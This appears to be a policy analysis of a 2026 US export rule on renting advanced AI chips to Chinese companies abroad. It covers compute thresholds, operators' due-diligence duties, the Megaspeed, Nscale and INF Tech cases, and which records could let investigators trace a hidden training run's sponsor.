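The TPP of a chip is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, this is

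1,979 × 8 = 15,832

and 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is about 758 H100s. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds.

| GPU | Trillion operations a second | Bits | TPP per GPU | GPUs at the threshold | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers of 8 GPUs |
| GB200 | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 racks of 72 GPUs |
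| GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 racks |
| Vera Rubin | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 | 86 | 1.2 racks |

The Vera Rubin figure is the speed Nvidia advertises for training. Nvidia advertises a higher speed for inference, and if the Commerce Department used that speed, a single rack would exceed the threshold.

These are small amounts of equipment for a modern data centre. At 140 kilowatts per rack, 300 GB200s draw about 0.6 megawatts. The invented 10-megawatt hall, with about 3,500 GPUs of that type, has 140 million TPP, nearly 12 times the threshold. A colocation host that measures only the whole hall could easily overlook a customer just above the threshold among a neocloud's other customers, but the neocloud could find that customer in its own allocation records in minutes.

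TPP measures computing speed, not the total use recorded on an invoice for GPU-hours. A customer that ran 300 GB200s for a year, at 35% of their full 16-bit speed, could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations without exceeding the threshold. That is about half of what 3,500 such chips could do in 60 days on the same assumptions. A customer willing to take that long could therefore train a fairly large model without any operator needing a licence.

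The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. A Chinese company that rents 200 GB200s at each of two separate sites gets 8 million TPP from each, which does not exceed the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 16 million and the operator needs a licence. Cross-connect orders and network records would help to show whether two sites work as one, though a cable between them would not be enough to prove it.

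Several small customers may also count together toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power provided to "companies" from restricted countries, and advises operators with several sites to consider keeping those customers' computing separate from everyone else's. An operator with many sites may not know its total unless it has a single list of customers and their parent companies. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider sending the government comments on the threshold and how to calculate the total.

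### Shell companies and the meaning of "knowledge"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) traces the test of headquarters and ultimate parent to November 2023, when the US began to require a licence to sell advanced chips to companies that the test covered, wherever they were located. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could not buy the chips without a licence. The November 2026 rule applies the same test to customers who rent.

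Under both tests, operators check for a parent company, but a sponsor need not be one. Suppose the invented hall is in Malaysia, the sponsor is headquartered in China, the shell company is Singaporean-owned, and the laboratory is an independent company in a third country. None of the parties with an account or a contract at the neocloud has a Chinese parent. But the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a company from a restricted country, directly or indirectly. A run that the sponsor ordered and paid for, and whose weights it will receive, could reasonably count as computing "for" the sponsor. On that reading, the rule covers parties further up the chain than those in most operators' records.

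Whether anyone breaks the rule then depends on what they knew. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The government can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them, so a neocloud can't protect itself by telling its staff not to ask about customers.

Ordinary operating records could become evidence of what an operator knew. If a neocloud's audit log showed daily logins from a Chinese laboratory's office, or its engineers had discussed the run with that laboratory's staff on Slack, the company would struggle to claim it thought the customer was Singaporean. The signs are weaker in the invented example. The large advance payment suggests that someone else is behind the shell company, but doesn't indicate that they are in China. A cautious neocloud would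 ask who they were, but a sponsor that had gone to this much trouble would probably have prepared an answer.

### Does a colocation host have to ask about its tenant's customers?

The rule is not entirely clear about what operators must find out. According to its summary, "data centers", chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, even through other companies. A colocation host runs a data centre in the everyday sense, so this requirement may well apply to it. The host's customer is its tenant, so read literally, the summary requires the host to find out who owns the tenant, but not who rents the tenant's GPUs.

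The licence requirement fits a host even less well. When a host supplies only space, power and cooling, the lessor or neocloud exports the chips, owns them and decides who uses them. The host might still count as the "operator of the overseas data center" when a tenant's use changes, but it could hardly apply for a licence without information that only the tenant has.

General Prohibition Ten, a separate part of the export regulations, forbids anyone to store, service, finance or use a controlled item if they know that somebody has exported or transferred it illegally, or is about to. A host that learned of a violation in one of its halls could be liable if it kept housing and repairing the servers. The prohibition doesn't require the host to investigate every tenant's customers, but the host can't ignore what its own staff have found out.

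The table sets out the most likely division of duties when the data centre is outside the United States.

| Layer | Position under the rule | Whom it has reason to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or server seller | Needs a licence if it knows of a restricted use when it exports | The buyer and the buyer's future renters |
| Bare-metal lessor | Needs a licence if its servers change to a restricted use; due diligence | The renter, its owners and its customers |
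| Neocloud | The same, as owner or operator of the servers | Account holders, their owners and anyone they act for |
| Colocation host | Due diligence if it counts as the data centre; licence duty unclear | The tenant and its owners |
| Sub-lessee | May need a licence as a party that transfers the capacity | Whoever uses the capacity |
| Site owner that only leases out the building | No specific duty | The host |

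A host that wants more certainty can add terms to the lease, for example by requiring the tenant to promise that it has no customers from restricted countries above the threshold. The host could then show a regulator that promise, but it would be relying on the word of the company it was supposed to check.

### Records the law requires and checks that firms choose

The summary of the 2026 rule does not specify which documents count as robust due diligence, so one operator might treat a full ownership chart as sufficient and another only a signed statement. The 2024 proposal listed the facts that a cloud company would have to collect, so investigators could have expected much the same file from every provider.

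Under export rules, companies involved in exports must generally keep their contracts, invoices and correspondence about the transaction for five years. This duty plainly covers the papers for a shipment of GPUs, but it is much less clear that it covers the logs of jobs customers later run on them. CoreWeave keeps its job records and audit logs for only three months.

The November rule adds a reporting duty for exports to five countries where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sending advanced chips to any of them now requires a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Exporters must report shipments that use this exemption. These reports should show which American company received the chips, but not who rents them.

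The clearest duty to name remote users applies to sales to China. Under a rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), a company that applies for a licence to sell certain AI chips there must give the government a list of remote end users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The list must also include companies located elsewhere if their ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the eight. The recipient of the chips must check its customers' identities rigorously enough to keep unauthorised users out. An investigator could compare the list with a data centre's login records, but the seller draws it up before the chips arrive, and the customers may be different a year later.

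China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that connect users to the internet, among others, to obtain users' real identities before serving them. The rule doesn't depend on chips and has no computing threshold, so it covers small customers as well as large ones. But it applies to the person or company that opens the account, so it would not identify a sponsor who lets somebody else open it.

### What chip suppliers now ask

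Within days of the US rule, chip sellers began to set stricter conditions than the law does. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report of 26 November, based on two people familiar with the matter, that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies. Nvidia had earlier refused to sell to customers that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

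Neither limit matches the rule, which allows rentals below 12,000,000 TPP, rentals for recommender systems and anything the Commerce Department licenses. A seller has good reason to be stricter than the rule. It needs a licence if it knows about a restricted use when it ships the chips, but it can't monitor how a neocloud divides them up afterwards. A complete ban is also easier to put in a contract, and much easier to explain to a regulator, than a calculation of TPP across linked data centres.

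*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements, so it is unclear how extensive the lists must be or whether anyone checks them.

Faisal presents export controls as the main reason for the lists. The lists would also help a company with more orders than chips identify which buyers have real customers. Nvidia can reportedly take back an allocation if the data centre is late, a condition unrelated to China.

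The requirement could give Nvidia an unusually broad view of the market. A neocloud normally knows only its own customers, but Nvidia could notice the same company renting from five neoclouds. That could address a problem Egan and Heim raised, in which a run is split between providers. Faisal writes that the requirement means Nvidia will know the end user before it ships a chip, but this is true only if the neocloud's customer is the end user. In the invented example, the list would name only the shell company, or not even that if the neocloud had submitted the list before the shell company existed.

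No law appears to require these lists. Nvidia can change its form or stop collecting it, and a neocloud that can buy second-hand chips doesn't have to fill it in. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia B300s have gone on sale since the rule took effect, many originally meant for data centres that served Chinese companies. Each resale also adds a buyer the original seller may never have checked.

### Will it work, and what will it cost?

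The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) argues that companies should not be able to get around limits on physical shipments by using data centres in third countries. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told CNBC that the rule was meant to "close off indirect access". Renting the best chips was previously legal, so the rule should stop companies that rented openly under their own names, even if determined sponsors can evade it.

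Enforcement against hidden customers is harder because the data centres are abroad and the main threat against them is to cut off future supplies. That threat matters a great deal to a neocloud that plans to keep buying Nvidia's chips, but much less to one set up for a single contract. The rule also threatens import restrictions, tighter licensing and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion, which suggests that the US government expects to need their help.

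Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on such rules, objects to another part of the document. The firm calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies "contestable". The dispute could affect what operators disclose. An operator that applies for a licence has to describe its service, and if the government thinks the service was already illegal, it might use the application against the operator. Some operators may prefer to drop their Chinese customers quietly, leaving no application that records who those customers were.

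The rule looks expensive so far. Faisal cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. The rental price of a B300 fell by about 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour. Nebius's shares fell by 26.7% and CoreWeave's by 19.9% in the second half of November, although investors were also reacting to other news about Nvidia in those weeks.

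The checks themselves should cost much less, at least for neoclouds. At $7.19 an hour each, 200 GPUs of the B300's generation cost about $12.6 million a year, so few customers come near the threshold on their own. For those that do, a neocloud can investigate who owns the customer for a small fraction of what that customer pays. Smaller customers are more of a problem, because a sponsor could divide a large order among several shell companies that each stay below the limit and appear unrelated.

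## How have hidden tenants come to light?

In three recent cases, outsiders learned that a Chinese company was, or was behind, a customer for Nvidia hardware in another country. The cases differ in legal seriousness. Before November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad, but sending the same chips to China required a licence. In the first case, US prosecutors are investigating whether the company Megaspeed committed crimes. The reports on the other two cases, Nscale and INF Tech, describe rentals.

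### Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and DayOne

DayOne Data Centers, a colocation host based in Singapore, leased 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia to a company called Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix is a wholly owned subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that sells Chinese customers remote access to Nvidia chips, according to *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026). Megaspeed did business with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The evidence connects Apex to Megaspeed but doesn't establish that Apex used the machines in DayOne's building.

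Core Scientific's figures imply that 18 megawatts would supply about 6,300 recent GPUs. If 140-kilowatt racks used all of the power, it would supply about 9,200. DayOne must have known that it had a large tenant, but its meters could not have shown who was logging in.

It is unclear what DayOne knew about Megaspeed's customers. ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) says that DayOne did not respond to a request for comment. Months earlier, in February 2026, Bridge Data Centres, a host owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites after the US government started to investigate Megaspeed. US banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian operation then tightened the wording of their loan documents in case a tenant broke US law.

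Alice Huang founded the neocloud Megaspeed in 2023, and Nvidia approved it within four days, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed had no accounts or past customers to check at that point, so Nvidia can't have based its approval on a record of how the company used its chips. Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia.

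#### How investigators and reporters followed the chain

Officials found Megaspeed before reporters did. According to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department, Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. Indirect sales matter because Nvidia's chips often reach a neocloud through a server manufacturer, in which case Nvidia's invoices may not list the final buyer.

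In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, US export-control agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement doesn't describe the suspicious activity or the inspectors' findings, and it announces no charges.

The case drew wide attention in November 2026, and reporters then traced Megaspeed's link to Alibaba. On 13 November, Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, followed the financing through companies in Singapore and Malaysia. They used Megaspeed's 2024 financial statements to map the group, which had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets.

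Ten days later, on 23 November, the Commerce Department filed a rule that added seven companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. This was the US government's first public step against the whole group. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reproduces the names, which include Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex. Anyone supplying them with items covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse. In the rule, the department cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, but it doesn't say that any of them has done so.

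The notice also only partly shows which companies are related. It doesn't name Apex's parent, so a reader would need another source to connect Apex to Alibaba. Four of the seven companies, including Speedmatrix, don't have "Megaspeed" in their names, so a host that searched its tenant list for "Megaspeed" would have missed them. The notice lists only four companies outside Singapore. If the group still has the seven overseas subsidiaries it had in 2024, at least three are not named.

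The US Entity List may give the wrong country for one company. 報新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Malaysia recognises only two of the three companies listed in Malaysia. The third is probably PT Megaspeed International, because "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company. The Hindustan Times reported that Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at the request of the US and found unused racks but no Nvidia GPUs. The chips could have gone elsewhere or never arrived, and delivery records could help to settle which.

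DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, the day after the blacklisting, and told them it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days. The news came out on 2 and 3 December through a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The size of the lease and its end date therefore come from unnamed people who knew what DayOne had told its lenders.

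Blacklisting a tenant does not obviously bar a landlord from leasing it floor space, although a host may not store or service chips that it knows were exported illegally. DayOne also had commercial reasons to leave. Its plans to sell shares in the US were on hold, and Bloomberg's sources said it would have to cut every link to Megaspeed to win investors back.

#### Did Apex buy machines or rent them?

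The fullest evidence on Apex comes from Megaspeed's internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals during 2024 and 2025, which Reuters reviewed. AsiaOne published the Reuters story as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the total in Singapore dollars. Apex appears often in the records, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). It had agreements for systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and for computing capacity through 2028, and its refundable deposits ran to billions of dollars, which could have paid for much of the hardware.

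The $13.3 billion covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it may count some of the same money more than once. It does not measure how much computing Alibaba used. About $300 million of it is agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia.

In 2024 and 2025, a sale to a Chinese-owned company needed a licence and a rental did not, so it makes a large legal difference whether Apex was buying machines or renting time on them. An agreement for "Blackwell-based systems" and a large refundable deposit are consistent with either. To tell which it was, an investigator would have to find out who owned the servers, who insured them and who could decide to move them.

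Alibaba denies wrongdoing. It says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Megaspeed also denies breaking the law. It told the Associated Press on 15 November that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and that outside lawyers were conducting an internal investigation (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*).

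The most serious allegation is that Megaspeed diverted chips into China. Bloomberg reported on 28 November that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. If the report is right, advanced chips did reach China, but the link to Huang doesn't prove that they came from Megaspeed. The chips' serial numbers might show whether they did.

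Officials and reporters also disagree about the investigation itself. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry stopped or changed hands after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted investigators in August 2025. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, compares these reports with a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments, which presents the Justice Department's role as the next step after the inspection. The statement says it corrects inaccurate reporting, but it gives no date for the handover and lists no investigative step after June 2025, so it doesn't rule out a pause.

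### Nscale, ByteDance and Tencent

Nscale, a British neocloud, rented GPUs at its data centre in Norway to Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The rental covered 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026).

Spring, Nscale's legal customer, provided 73% of its revenue in 2025, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Nscale very likely knew who owned a customer it depended on so heavily, but outsiders, including potential investors, did not. Nscale made no direct mention of ByteDance in its filing for a US share listing, and a supporting document identified Spring only as a significant customer.

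Anyone who looked up Spring's owner could still get from that filing to ByteDance. The same kind of disclosure identified CoreWeave as Core Scientific's only colocation customer, though Nscale named only the subsidiary and left readers to find the parent. Dina and Morales both published their articles on 23 September 2026, while Nscale was preparing to sell shares. Nscale would have had no reason to publish the filing if it had stayed private.

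The later reports rely more on human sources than on documents. At the start of December, the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported deals worth about $3 billion between Nscale and Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) says that the customers include the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent, and that the deals are at different stages. Tencent plans to lease capacity in Indonesia involving about 6,000 GB300 chips.

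At 140 kilowatts per 72-chip rack, those chips would need about 12 megawatts, slightly more than the invented hall. At the recent B300 price of $7.19 an hour, they would cost about $380 million a year, although a customer with a multi-year contract would probably pay less. The $3 billion must therefore cover several years, many more chips than Tencent's, or both. That figure is the value of agreements, so it doesn't show how much computing any Chinese company has used so far.

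The chips stayed in Nscale's data centres and the customers used them remotely, so none of this amounts to smuggling. Under the new US rule, however, Nscale would have to apply for a licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, Bloomberg reported on 19 November (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*). The 2,304 B200s have roughly seven times the computing power that triggers the licence requirement, and Tencent's GB300s would have 30 times as much.

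It is still unknown whether ByteDance uses the chips in Norway to recommend TikTok videos or to train language models, and neither the filing nor the press reports can show which. The answer could determine whether Nscale needs the licence, given the exemption for recommender systems such as TikTok's. Nscale's job records might show how the chips are used, if ByteDance schedules its jobs with Nscale's software.

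### INF Tech, Indosat and Aivres

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on a longer supply chain that ended with INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server manufacturer in California. Aivres sold 32 racks of GB200s (2,304 GPUs, at 72 per rack) to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Indosat made them available to INF Tech from a data centre in Jakarta.

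According to the Journal, Indosat already had INF Tech lined up as its customer when it bought the servers, and Aivres had helped with the arrangement. Neither Indosat nor Aivres would have needed to search its records to identify the user. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat said it applied the same checks to foreign customers regardless of country.

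Shipping and sales records would have let an investigator trace the hardware from Nvidia to Aivres and then to Indosat, but no further, because the servers never moved on to INF Tech. The Journal's reporting connected them to INF Tech, which required seeing its agreement with Indosat or talking to a person who knew about it.

The argument over this case was mostly about whether US law should allow such a deal, partly because Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer that the US had blacklisted in 2023, owned about a third of Aivres. The blacklisting did not cover Aivres, a US company. AsiaOne reported that Megaspeed also dealt with a supplier linked to Inspur. At 40,000 TPP for each GB200, INF Tech's machines came to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold in the rule that followed a year later.

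### What gave each user away?

The table compares the evidence publicly known to have helped expose a company in each chain. Investigators may have used other records without saying so.

| Evidence | Megaspeed | Nscale | INF Tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government monitoring and inspection | Led officials to Megaspeed | None reported | None reported |
| Supplier's sales records | Officials requested them from Nvidia | None reported | Sales through Aivres became known through the press |
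| Company filings and accounts | Listed the group's subsidiaries | Named Spring but not ByteDance | None reported |
| Internal documents and unnamed sources | Showed Apex's deals; revealed DayOne's exit | Revealed the Tencent deal | Probably important |
| Lenders | DayOne told them about its exit | None reported | None reported |
| Power readings, GPU telemetry or job logs | None reported | None reported | None reported |

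Operators have detailed technical records, but as the last row shows, no public account of these cases mentions a power trace, a login address or a job log. This is partly because each case was about who had access to the chips, which contracts and ownership records show more directly. No one outside the companies had to show that a training run had taken place, and the public evidence doesn't establish that one did in any of the three cases.

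Technical records are also harder for outsiders to get. A company preparing to sell shares has to tell investors about its largest customers, but it doesn't have to publish those customers' logins. Prosecutors can demand logs and keep them secret while they investigate, so the Megaspeed case may yet depend on evidence that is not public.

Anyone investigating a hidden tenant would have to request job records quickly. Reporters identified ByteDance's 2025 rental in September 2026, and Reuters described Megaspeed's 2024 and 2025 deals that December. By then, a neocloud that kept job records for only three months, as CoreWeave does, would have deleted those from 2025. When a case begins with a news report, paperwork may be the only remaining record of the earliest jobs.

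DayOne had to explain to its lenders why Speedmatrix, an 18-megawatt tenant, was leaving, though the lenders hadn't discovered Speedmatrix themselves. So banks may learn about a problem tenant before the public does, and each person told makes a leak more likely. Lenders can also press a host to ask questions that it would rather not ask a paying customer. Bridge's banks did something similar when they changed their loan documents.

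In the two cases that involved a subsidiary, it did relatively little to hide the user. ByteDance owned Spring and Alibaba owned Apex, so somebody who had the subsidiary's name could identify the user from ownership records. INF Tech was a direct customer under its own name. None of the three cases exposed a sponsor like the one in the invented example, which owns no company in the chain.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

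These cases don't show how often hidden tenants are caught, because they exclude every chain that stayed hidden. The three exposed users could be most of those that existed or a tiny fraction. Filings and insiders exposed these users, but that doesn't establish them as the best way to find hidden users in general.

The companies involved were also unusually easy to notice. Megaspeed bought more from Nvidia than anyone else in South-East Asia. Nscale and DayOne both wanted American investors, who expect to know where a company's revenue comes from. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are well known in China, and US officials and journalists were already looking for Chinese companies with access to advanced chips. A hidden sponsor from a country that attracts less suspicion might have used the same arrangements without being reported.

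The long timescale also helped the investigators. Megaspeed's records cover two years of deals and capacity through 2028, so many employees, suppliers and bankers had a chance to see the names. The shell company in the invented example has no lender to reassure, no shares to sell and no well-known parent, and its 60-day run could end before anyone had reason to ask about it.

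## Which records, put together, could name a run's sponsor?

None of the operators in the invented example knows who the sponsor is, but each has records about the company next to it in the chain. An investigator with the legal power to demand all these records could follow the run from one company's files to the next, but only where both sets of files share a detail, such as a serial number or a payment reference.

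### From the hall to the shell company

Suppose the investigator starts at the hall. The host's power readings show a steady 10 megawatts for 60 days, its rack plan shows which racks drew the power, and its contract identifies the lessor. Cross-connect orders and visitor records may also identify the neocloud. But the host has no list of who rented the servers.

A rack map that lists serial numbers by position connects the host's records to the lessor's, because the host identifies a machine by its place in the building and the lessor identifies it by serial number. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that companies hand over such a map before an inspection, along with an inventory and the shipping and receiving logs. They note that US record-keeping rules for exports don't generally cover inventory logs. The investigator therefore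 depends on what the lessor keeps for its own purposes.

The lessor's allocation records show that the neocloud had the machines with those serial numbers during the 60 days. The neocloud may use its own host names for them, so the investigator also needs its inventory to match names to serial numbers. The job records then show which account ran a job on those machines, and the investigator can use the account number to find the order form, the invoice and the shell company.

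Dates are the easiest detail to match because they appear in every company's files, but they can mislead. If the hall is in Malaysia, its meters may record local time while the neocloud's logs use universal time, which is eight hours behind. A job that started at 3 a.m. local time on 2 March would appear in the logs under 1 March.

Comparing total GPU-hours helps check the match. The run used 3,500 GPUs for 60 days, or 5.04 million GPU-hours. If the invoice shows that figure and the job records for the long run add up to 4.9 million, the account had little capacity left for another large job. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar comparison in regular audits, with cloud companies reporting each customer's total computing twice a year. A neocloud that deletes job records after three months would have to keep running totals.

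| From | To | Shared detail | What the first party can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Lessor | Rack position and dates | Who rents the servers |
| Lessor | Neocloud | Serial number and rental dates | Who rents from the neocloud |
| Neocloud | Shell company | Account number | Who is behind the account |
| Neocloud | Laboratory | Network address and time of login | Whom the laboratory was working for |
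| Neocloud | Shell company's bank | Payment reference, amount and date | Where the shell company got the money |
| Shell company's bank | Sponsor | Payment reference, amount and date | What the money was for |

### Two trails beyond the shell company

Beyond the shell company, network addresses lead to the people who did the work, and payments lead to the party that funded it. An internet provider might confirm that a login came from the laboratory's office, and the shell company's bank might show a transfer from the sponsor. Those records would show that the laboratory used the cluster and that the sponsor gave the shell company money, but they wouldn't prove that the laboratory was working for the sponsor.

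The operators' record most likely to link a run directly to its sponsor is a flow record that shows the finished weights going to an address the sponsor owns. If the laboratory delivered the weights from its own office instead, the link will be in the laboratory's contracts and messages with the sponsor, or in the memory of somebody who worked on the run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies look for covert projects by using financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and by interviewing researchers and people close to them.

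A US smuggling case shows how an investigator can match payments by amount and date. According to court documents reported by The Wire China, Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to the Texas company Hao Global on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hao Global's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, paid the same amount to Lenovo as a deposit on 2,400 Nvidia GPUs. The US Department of Justice says Hsu and Hao Global have pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities.

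The matching amounts suggest whose money paid the deposit. Tracing the money one step further back took regulatory filings, in which a supplier claimed that Fortune Global was a subsidiary of another company, Shengda. Shengda did not respond to The Wire China's request for comment. The deposit was less than 3% of the $55.6 million order, so it can't show who would have paid the rest.

### An invented example with five halls

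An investigator may also know that somebody trained a particular model but not where. Suppose five halls could have hosted the run and no evidence yet favours any of them, so each starts with a probability of 20%. All five had fast power meters running. In Hall A, the readings set off an alarm that catches 96% of training and has a 1% false-alarm rate, the figures Kimpson and colleagues reported for their simulated data centre.

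The probability that Hall A hosted the run seems to be

(0.20 × 0.96) / (0.20 × 0.96 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.192 / 0.200 = 96%

This calculation assumes that if Hall A did not host the run, it was doing something that rarely sets off the alarm, such as inference. But a hall that was training a different model would set it off just as often as the right hall. Suppose half of the halls that didn't host the run were training something else. The chance of an alarm in a wrong hall is then

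0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.485

and the probability for Hall A becomes

0.192 / (0.192 + 0.80 × 0.485) = 0.192 / 0.580 = 33%

Even a perfect detector would hardly help. It would leave Hall A at 33%, because it would confirm only that the hall was training something. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that if a site is allowed to fine-tune models or do small training runs, their method will detect those too, and that it takes other evidence to tell which run a signal belongs to and how large the run was.

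The investigator therefore needs details that are specific to the run. Suppose the laboratory's emails give the run's start and end dates, and Hall A's load rose and fell on those dates. If a wrong hall had a 1 in 20 chance of matching by coincidence, the probability for Hall A would rise from 33% to 91%. The billing meter's 15-minute averages are enough for this comparison.

Ruling out other halls also helps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. If this cleared two of the other four halls, Hall A's probability would start at 33%, and the power alarm alone would raise it to about 50%.

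Finding the hall is only one step towards the sponsor. Suppose the investigator is 91% sure of the hall, 95% sure that the shell company's account ran the job there, 90% sure that the laboratory used the account, and 60% sure that the laboratory was working for the suspected sponsor. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps are correct, the probability that the whole chain is right is

0.91 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 47%

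Complete certainty about the hall would raise overall confidence only to 51%. Raising confidence in the last step from 60% to 95%, perhaps with a copy of the contract between the laboratory and the sponsor, would bring the overall figure to 74%.

### Which records to save first

The table ranks the main records by how directly they help identify the sponsor. The three-month and seven-day periods are CoreWeave's, and other neoclouds' may differ.

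| Record | Bearing on the sponsor | How easy to falsify | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or messages between sponsor and laboratory | Show who gave the instructions | Hard if both sides have copies | Until both sides delete them |
| Transfers into the shell company's account | Show who supplied the money | Hard, though money can pass through other companies first | Usually years |
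| Guarantees and ownership papers | Strong, but may not exist or may name only a backer | Moderate, because owners can use stand-ins | Usually years |
| Address that received the weights | Strong if it belongs to the sponsor | Moderate, because another company can receive them first | No standard period |
| Support messages | Usually point to the laboratory | Moderate | Varies |
| Login addresses | Usually point to the laboratory | Moderate, because a VPN hides the real address | 3 months |
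| Program output | Occasionally contains a client's or project's name | Easy | 7 days |
| Job records | None, but they tie the run to an account | Easy for job names, hard for machines and dates | 3 months |
| Door logs and video | Rarely any | Hard for a visitor's identity, easy for the employer's name | About 30 days for video |
| Serial numbers and allocation records | None, but they tie the machines to a renter | Easy for printed labels, harder for electronic readings | Probably years |
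| Average power readings | None | Hard for a tenant | Usually years |

The records closest to the sponsor tend to last longest, so an investigator should first ask the neocloud to stop deleting its program output, network records, audit logs and job records. The program output is lost soonest, but the audit logs and job records matter more. Without those logs and job records, bank records might still prove that the sponsor paid for 3,500 GPUs, but it would be much harder to prove that anyone trained a model on the GPUs or to show which laboratory logged in.

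The investigator should next ask the host for its video and the lessor for any GPU readings it stores. The bank's records can usually wait a few weeks. The sponsor or the laboratory may delete their messages to each other if they learn of the investigation, so the investigator may need to seize those messages before openly approaching anybody in the chain.

Even a serial number can be false. In March 2026 US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. They allege that the men filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to hide that the real ones were gone. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say cameras filmed people removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies' boxes. The dummies allegedly also went undetected in a Commerce Department audit.

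Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking that equipment works and checking its labels for signs of tampering. A stronger test is to have a running chip prove its identity cryptographically. A lessor whose software reads serial numbers through the BMC already has better evidence than an inspector who reads labels.

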